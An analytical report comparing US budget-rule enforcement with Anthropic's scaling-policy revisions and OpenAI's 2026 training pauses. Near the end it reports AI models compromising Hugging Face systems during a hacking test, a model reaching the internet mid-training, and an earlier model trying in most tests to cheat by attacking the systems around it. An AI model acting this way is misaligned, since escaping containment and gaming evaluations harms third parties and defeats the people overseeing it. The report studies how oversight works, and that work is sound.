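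Senate procedure makes it somewhat harder to erase the balances. The majority party can pass certain budget bills with 51 votes, as it did in March 2021 and July 2025. Such a bill is not supposed to include a clause cancelling the pay-as-you-go consequences, and including one could take 60 votes. The majority therefore usually needs help from the other party to avoid the cuts. In 2025 it got this help in the law that ended a government shutdown. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) records two balances of zero, and OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026), from June, shows no balance carried over.

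Early in 2026, Congress passed a spending law that excluded most of its own budgetary effects from the scorecards and extended the automatic Medicare cuts into 2033.

### Repeal, postponement and accounting

A legislature can avoid automatic cuts by openly repealing them, postponing them or changing the accounts that trigger them. A repeal may end the whole scheme, as in 2002, or cancel the cuts once and leave the rule in place, as in November 2025. In both cases, the public can see what Congress gave up because the old limit or balance is on record.

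Postponing a balance keeps it on record and forces Congress to return to it, so a later Congress could in principle decide to pay. But Congress eventually erased the balances it postponed in 2021 and 2022, and nothing suggests that it delayed them to give itself time to find the money.

Changes to the accounting are harder to see. Congress can label spending an emergency or write into a law that its costs do not count. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) estimates that $17.07 trillion was kept off the ten-year scorecard or removed from it. Congress erased $6.85 trillion after OMB had recorded it. The other $10.22 trillion, or 60%, was never entered in the balances, and the researchers had to reconstruct it from the estimates for 82 separate laws. Some of these exclusions were part of the original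 2010 agreement, including the one for emergencies, and few people would want a pandemic relief law to trigger automatic cuts. The largest exclusion, however, was $3.9 trillion for a 2012 tax law.

Another way to change the accounting is to change the baseline, the forecast against which officials measure a law's cost. Many tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025. Extending them counts as a large cost if the baseline has them expiring, but as no cost if it has them continuing. Congress's estimators published figures for the July 2025 law on both baselines, showing $3.4 trillion of extra deficits on the first and $366 billion of savings on the second. The administration counted $1.4 trillion of savings.

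This change did not disable the trigger, because the 2010 law specifies its own baseline. OMB objected to that baseline in a footnote but still had to enter $444 billion a year on the ten-year scorecard, so Congress had to erase the balance openly. Congress could still rewrite the rule, but because the law set the method of measurement, it could not avoid the cuts quietly by switching baselines.

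### Were the rules empty?

The case that they were is strongest for the 2010 law, which has not caused any cuts in 16 years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, calls pay-as-you-go one of the smartest tools but complains in *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* that "Congress never abides by it". The law may have discouraged some smaller bills, but it did not prevent any of the large ones in the table.

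The spending caps have a better record. The Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* (2023) compares actual discretionary spending with CBO's projections from before the 2011 law. Spending was lower than projected in every year from 2012 to 2019, even though Congress raised the caps four times and exempted nearly $2 trillion in spending over the decade. The projection assumed that most spending would grow with inflation, and some of the fall might have happened anyway as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Lawmakers also had a reason to move programmes into mandatory spending, which the caps did not cover. But eight years of spending below the projection is hard to explain if the caps did nothing. The caps also changed the bargaining, because anyone who wanted more money needed 60 Senate votes for a higher cap.

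A weaker defence of the rules is that they make evasion visible. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* (2025) appeared three days after the president signed the law. A company board can revise its own safety policy with less exposure. However, Congress had also erased the balances publicly in December 2024, and this did not deter it from erasing a larger amount eleven months later.

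Whether an automatic cut survived seems to have depended more on its size than on publicity. The 2% Medicare cut has lasted for more than a decade, and the caps partly survived. In 1990, Congress faced losing a third of non-exempt spending and negotiated a substitute. In 2025, the required cut was larger than the combined budgets of the programmes that were supposed to bear it, and Congress cancelled it.

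## Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has set limits on its own work in its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. It also judges whether it has reached those limits and can change them by a vote of its board, which puts it in much the same position as Congress with its budget rules. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

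### The 2023 design

The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It protected against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the matching protections in place. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, but promised to write the tests for each new level by the time it had a model at the level below.

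Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The pause would end once Anthropic judged that it could comply.

Training continues after a model is tested, so Anthropic planned to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and at least every three months. It also wanted a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model that passed would need six times the effective compute to become dangerous. The next test would then come before the buffer ran out.

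The policy always had an escape clause. In the first version, 1.0, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024 to say that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, although the clause was in a footnote and many readers missed its significance.

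### The protections of May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The most visible protections were classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers, blocking material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The company also made the weights harder to steal, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

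Since October 2024, Anthropic's rules had required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but it felt that it could no longer make a good enough argument for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The trigger therefore fired because somebody judged that the argument had become too weak.

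Nine months later, the evidence was not much better. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk, despite a well-funded randomised trial whose results were forthcoming. In an announcement the same day, Anthropic said that a "wet-lab" trial, in which people do real laboratory work, had produced ambiguous results. This was apparently the same trial. Anthropic added that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Even a clear result would therefore have provided little evidence about the models then on sale.

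The 2025 rules implied that Anthropic could move a model out of ASL-3 by making the case that it did not need those protections. Anthropic had already been unable to make that case, and each new model was more capable than the last. The current policy removes even this option for weapons-related protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits Anthropic to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time". The company can change the details and exempt trusted users from the classifiers, but the policy has no procedure for concluding that the original concern was mistaken.

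This is a ratchet, though it burdens Anthropic fairly little. The models stay on sale, and Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. Karnofsky was unsure whether blocking these particular uses had been worth the effort, but believed the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. The classifiers were ready when the trigger was met largely because researchers knew the policy would require them. This effect follows from Kydland and Prescott's reasoning when people expect a restriction to be enforced.

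### Eight revisions

Anthropic has published eight revisions since 2023. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Effective date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Turned an automatic trigger into a "checkpoint" and doubled the maximum testing interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI-research threshold in two and dropped the promise to write the next level's tests in advance |
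| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removed more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause and introduced regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Reworded the AI-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let an oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
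| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the AI-research threshold again and restricted which staff see unredacted risk reports |

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the automatic trigger for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The first version of the policy required stronger protections for a model that could do this, while version 2.0 required only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out the threats, and no longer thought that these abilities, at the level it had set, justified ASL-3.

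Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. The board no longer had to approve the tests beforehand, and informal estimates replaced the sixfold buffer. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often for the old procedure. A broader requirement can catch dangers that a fixed test misses, and this one led to the activation of ASL-3. But it is harder for an outsider to tell when a broad requirement should have triggered stricter safeguards.

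In notices on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted to several lapses under the first version of the policy. Its latest tests had been three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. Version 2.0 addressed two of these problems by extending the deadline from three months to six and removing the buffer. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had made teams rush and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. Both reasons are sensible, but the extension was much longer than the three-day delay.

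Anthropic announced that rewrite prominently, and the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* relayed the announcement. Anthropic was less open about a change in March 2025, when it dropped its promise to write the tests for the next level in advance and committed instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy document records both parts of this change, but the notice on the website mentions only the new commitment.

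The old promise had been important to the policy's defenders. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes an online argument about whether the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, dismissed the complaint that it did not, citing among other things the company's commitment to define, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level. Anthropic dropped that commitment seven weeks before it reached ASL-3.

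Version 2.2 changed the security standard on 14 May 2025, even closer to the activation, which came eight days later. Until then, ASL-3 security had excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. The biological threat it was concerned about involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that got around the model's safeguards for any request than from theft of the model's weights. The few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft.

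The reasoning is plausible, but the timing suggests the company adjusted the requirement to what it could deliver. Karnofsky later wrote that some people had believed ASL-3 would stop even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Mowshowitz complains more generally that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The change was public, but outsiders had about a week to object before it took effect in practice. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator asked for public comments when it proposed to update its standard for reactor protection systems.

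### Dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised that the company would not build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. The company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the higher thresholds, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe. This would probably require security that could resist thieves backed by a capable state. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. Its own, more modest plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections and publishing its assessment of the risks.

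The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones that it uses only internally. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, nonbinding goals. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether development should continue. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they also need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company in the public interest. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the trust.

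Two commitments to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

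The restriction in the first commitment can end when a competitor catches up, even though that does not make Anthropic's model safer. This unusual condition follows from the company's view that a delay is worthwhile only while nobody else is about to take the same risk. Anthropic also concedes that it will often be unable to tell whether either commitment applies, because it would need to know about competitors' unreleased models.

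Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong protections that it could lower if others did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The protections already in force did not change.

Anthropic made the main change openly, publishing a long explanation of version 3.0. But it also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for that in the new policy.

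### Rewording the AI-research threshold

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the point at which AI speeds up AI research. From March 2025 it had two thresholds. A model crossed the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from models that pursue the wrong goals and explain how it had dealt with them. A model crossed the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

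On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For this reason, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which was part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 of the policy removed the lower threshold.

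The remaining threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers asked whether this meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) adopted the second meaning, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. The threshold would be met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and AI could plausibly be a substantial cause.

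In the policy's worked example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which would require 81-fold growth (9 × 9).

Version 3.4 added a second comparison in July. If r is the current rate of progress, r₀ the rate expected without AI's help, and r₁ the fastest earlier rate sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, the two tests are:

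April: r ≥ 2r₀

July: r ≥ 2r₀ and r ≥ 2r₁

Suppose that effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, that it would now grow only threefold without AI because good ideas have become harder to find, and that AI brings it back to ninefold. Since 9 = 3 × 3, one year of progress with AI equals two years without it, so the April test is met. The July test is not met, because progress is no faster than it used to be. To meet it, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold a year.

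Anthropic made this change deliberately, because it wants the threshold to detect the start of a process in which better AI produces still better AI at an increasing rate. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. That is a fair reason, but the change also made the trigger harder to set off. The April wording required only that continued progress "could" lead to greater acceleration, but since July this has to seem "likely".

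Anthropic disclosed both the April and the July rewordings. It described the April one as mostly a clarification, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog. The most important may have been the word "expect", which let the company use a forecast to declare the threshold met.

### From August to November 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the July rewording among the changes to the policy. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. AI had made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that it had doubled the speed. If that was correct, the April wording would probably have led to the same conclusion as the July wording.

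METR, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky, was less confident. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the report understated the acceleration, and that those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. For the previous report, from February, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

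METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase.

The test requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central estimate is that the rate of progress has doubled, which would meet the test only if AI had caused all of the acceleration. For example, if the rate had risen from 1 to 2 and AI had caused 60% of the increase, the rate without AI would now be 1.4, and the actual rate would be only about 1.4 times that. The estimate is also uncertain enough that the test may or may not have been met.

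Outsiders cannot easily check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was still allowed to disclose the redactions. Anthropic had stronger rights over an earlier review of a different section of the August report. It could have blocked publication altogether, although it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

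On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", not on the performance of current models. In the previous version of the prospectus, the company had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both assessments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

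### What the old and new policies require

The current threshold is close to AI R&D-5, the higher of the two old ones. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had already defined AI R&D-5 in terms of fitting two years of progress into one, so readers can compare what a declaration would have meant under each policy.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A model at the threshold, or one that Anthropic cannot show to be far enough below it | Doubled progress, observed or expected |
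| Security | ASL-4, aimed at thieves backed by capable states | Research projects on stronger security |
| Reporting | An argument that the new protections are adequate | A Risk Report with at least one outside review |
| If protections are not ready | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the escape clause | Continue, unless a commitment about competitors applies |

The old trigger applied to models, so Anthropic could have argued in November that the trigger had not fired. But the company was uncertain about Mythos 5.2, and uncertainty had been enough to activate ASL-3 the year before. The old policy would then have required security against state-backed theft. Karnofsky wrote in February that the company could not plausibly achieve this within two years without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down to similar effect. Anthropic would have had to stop, use the escape clause or rewrite the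 policy, and it had already rewritten the policy.

Under the current policy, the declaration changes much less. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. It had also built an automated system that it judged to be at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates this system to 6 October. The plan also calls for keeping and analysing records of all critical development work.

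The main new obligation is outside review, but its scope is unclear. One part of the policy lists review among the steps Anthropic plans at this threshold. Another requires it only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold, and the November declaration did not name such a model. The trust can request a review at any time, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticised the trust for not doing so in August. The practical effect may be small while METR continues to review the reports anyway.

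### Did heavy consequences distort the measurements?

Karnofsky's main argument for version 3.0 was that the old policy gave Anthropic a strong reason not to notice that it had crossed a threshold. Declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could have forced the company to stop work while its competitors continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure and worried about how it would affect future assessments.

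The calculation from the hurricane example applies here. Suppose a company would lose 100 if it wrongly declared a dangerous model safe. If it would lose 1 by declaring the model dangerous, because it would have to add some filters, it should do so once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If it would lose 50, because it would have to stop work for a year, it is in the company's interest to wait until the chance exceeds 50%. A harsher consequence therefore delays the declaration, even if everyone does the calculation honestly.

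Later events fit this fairly well. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on weak evidence when the protections were manageable, and declared the AI-research threshold met once doing so no longer required a pause. But the second decision has other possible explanations. The models had improved, METR had just published its findings, and the declaration appeared in a prospectus. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to be candid that was unrelated to its safety policy.

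The August report is harder to explain with Karnofsky's argument. The pause commitment had been gone for almost six months, yet METR found Anthropic's assessment too reassuring. This may have been an honest disagreement about difficult evidence, but it suggests that removing a commitment to pause is not enough to make a company's self-assessment reliable.

Even if Karnofsky is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have addressed it by letting an outside party decide whether the company had crossed the threshold. The Supreme Court objected to letting an officer whom Congress could dismiss trigger the budget cuts, and an AI company's staff are much less independent than that officer was. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still an experiment, that few suitable organisations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff, and that the company could do little about an unreasonable verdict based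 on confidential evidence. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could do more to help such organisations develop, for example by committing to work with them.

### Would pausing alone help?

The other argument for version 3.0 is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky expected some competitors to treat a pause as an opportunity, and the pause might even help them raise money and recruit staff.

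Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also be a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could lead others to act. A report that admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a launch would not have the same effect. Karnofsky replies that a company will be unable to prove its models safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. If it paused that early, it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

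The disagreement depends largely on how convincing the evidence would be. Anthropic's experience with biological weapons risk supports Karnofsky's view, since nine months of work after it activated ASL-3 did not produce evidence that would persuade a sceptical government. The evidence on AI research looks stronger, because an outside evaluator has now measured an acceleration. That might make a pause more persuasive than Karnofsky expected in February, although Anthropic's redactions make it less so.

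The case against pausing alone also depends on how long the pause lasts. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 suggest that a company can stop for a week or two without falling behind its competitors. The old policy could have required Anthropic to stop for years, and the case against doing that alone is much stronger. That case does not rule out a promise to pause for a month while outsiders examine the evidence, because a month would set Anthropic back little enough that it could keep the promise.

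### Broken promises

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, as Karnofsky and other defenders of the change say, but people at the company had encouraged others to see it as a firmer commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, meaning that the company could not abandon it when tempted to. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression.

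According to Mowshowitz, many people who worried about AI relied on the policy as a compromise that made it acceptable for Anthropic to keep building more powerful models, because the company would stop if it could not do so safely. On this view, Anthropic had already received the support it wanted in return for a restriction it later removed.

Dropping the promise to pause resembles breaking the promise not to build levees on the flood plain, but Kydland and Prescott's argument applies only if the original promise was worth making. Karnofsky thinks an unconditional promise to pause was a mistake from the beginning, in which case dropping it corrected an error. That view is harder to accept because Anthropic credits the policy with forcing it to build better safeguards. Karnofsky believes this pressure came more from the embarrassment of missing a public goal than from the threat of a pause.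 If so, the Roadmap should work almost as well. Its first results are encouraging, but Anthropic chose goals it expected to be achievable.

The critics do not all want the old policy back. Habryka calls it unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it, but should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before a launch forced it to, and now treats its policies as statements of intent. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at significant cost.

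Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The escape clause would also have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

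They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reporting, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". They suggest Anthropic could promise a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, and require the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. These promises would be much easier to keep than a pause, and outsiders could check them without measuring what a model can do.

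## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a written rule for halting development. OpenAI paused some of its training twice later that year. The rule explains only part of what happened, because managers made several of the decisions without a written requirement.

### What High and Critical mean

The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or badly injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The thresholds for cyberattacks are as follows:

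| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit important security flaws automatically | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| During development | Security controls | Safeguards and security controls that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
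| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The same |

In 2025, OpenAI had specified security controls and example safeguards only for High models. For a Critical model, its framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and controls. Read literally, this requirement ends the halt once OpenAI has written the new standards, even if it does not yet meet them. Another part of the framework closes this gap by requiring adequate safeguards throughout a Critical model's development.

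To check whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that should cause concern. When a model reaches those scores, the company still makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and it can order slower studies by experts first. The halt therefore depends on human judgment, as Anthropic's stricter protections did in 2025.

Some of OpenAI's Critical thresholds are very high. For AI research, one version requires models to improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for the same danger requires the pace of progress to double.

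### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive appoints its members for one-year terms and makes the final decision or designates someone else to make it. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which, in the framework's words, cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

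The advisers therefore owe their positions to the person they advise, a weakness similar to the one the Supreme Court found in the Comptroller General's role. Likewise, the group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides whether to make them.

The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports this claim.

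If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI scored 80 and a rival 30, the clause would let OpenAI go down to 31. If the rival had the same clause, it could not respond by going lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's, so the two would not push each other down to zero. But if a third developer released a similar model with safeguards at 5, OpenAI could go down to 6.

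Another provision of the framework takes competitors into account but does not require an announcement. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not invoke either provision in the four posts about Astra, its new model, that it published in August and September.

### From July to November

In July 2026, OpenAI models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's training pauses followed over the next two and a half months.

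| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stops its most advanced models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet |
| 7 August | It announces that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and pauses Astra work that falls short of new security standards |
| 18 August | It announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
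| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It announces that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | It stops a training run after a model reaches the internet |
| About 25 September | It pauses all other training and testing of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Reuters reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
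| 1 October | The second pause ends |
| November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

### Did Astra meet the threshold?

OpenAI's wording became firmer over about four weeks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) was the first to say that the model "meets" it.

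Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI did use the word "determined" that day, but only to say that Astra "may have" such capabilities. Fortune also said that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold. A reader would conclude that Astra had reached it, a finding OpenAI did not make until two weeks later.

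The difference affects what OpenAI had to do. The instruction to halt development applies to models that have reached Critical. A separate passage requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. In August, only the duty to add safeguards clearly applied. By 1 September, when the duty to halt would also have applied, OpenAI had written new security requirements and could argue that it had already met the condition for ending a halt. The duty to halt, the strictest rule in the framework, therefore never stopped all work on Astra.

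This sequence was convenient for OpenAI, but it may also have been safer than waiting for certainty. It resembles the buffer that Karnofsky proposed and fits his argument about heavy consequences. Announcing that Astra might be Critical caused OpenAI fairly little disruption, because the company paused only the work that fell short of its new standards. If "cannot rule out" had meant stopping everything, OpenAI would have had more reason to keep testing until it could rule the danger out.

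The published evidence for the final designation is strong on ability but weaker on breadth. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

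The threshold requires success against "many" such systems, and these examples cover only a few. OpenAI presumably had more evidence than it described, and publishing all of it would help attackers. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot confirm or refute the finding, which OpenAI reached by applying a scale it wrote itself.

### Why OpenAI stopped training

Two kinds of pause overlapped in August. The framework required OpenAI to protect Astra better during development, so the company paused Astra work in places that were not yet secure enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

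The two-week pause was broader. It applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The framework does not require such a pause after a security incident. OpenAI said it needed time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring.

The exact dates of the two-week pause are unclear. OpenAI said it came after the July incident and described it in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause began in July, the finding about Astra cannot have caused it. Condon's Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), dates the first halt to July and links it to the Hugging Face attack. But according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".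 It seems most likely that managers chose the two-week pause, and that the finding about Astra later gave them a written reason to keep some of the work on hold.

### What restarting required

After the July incident, OpenAI checked research jobs one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls and others needed changes first. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra, and on 18 August many of its jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first. A general halt would have stopped this research, which was needed to end the halt.

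OpenAI set stricter conditions for restarting the largest run. It would first train and test models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that the models act as their developers intend. It restarted the run ten days later, once its new requirements were in force. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

*Path to Astra* does not identify who approved the restart or which results were decisive. None of the four posts mentions the Safety Advisory Group, although the framework gives it a role in assessing safeguards. The group may have done this work without OpenAI saying so. American reactor operators must keep a record that lets an outsider check a decision to restart a reactor, but OpenAI published no comparable record of its decision.

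It gave more evidence for the release itself. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, before counting OpenAI's other filters. Another test gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

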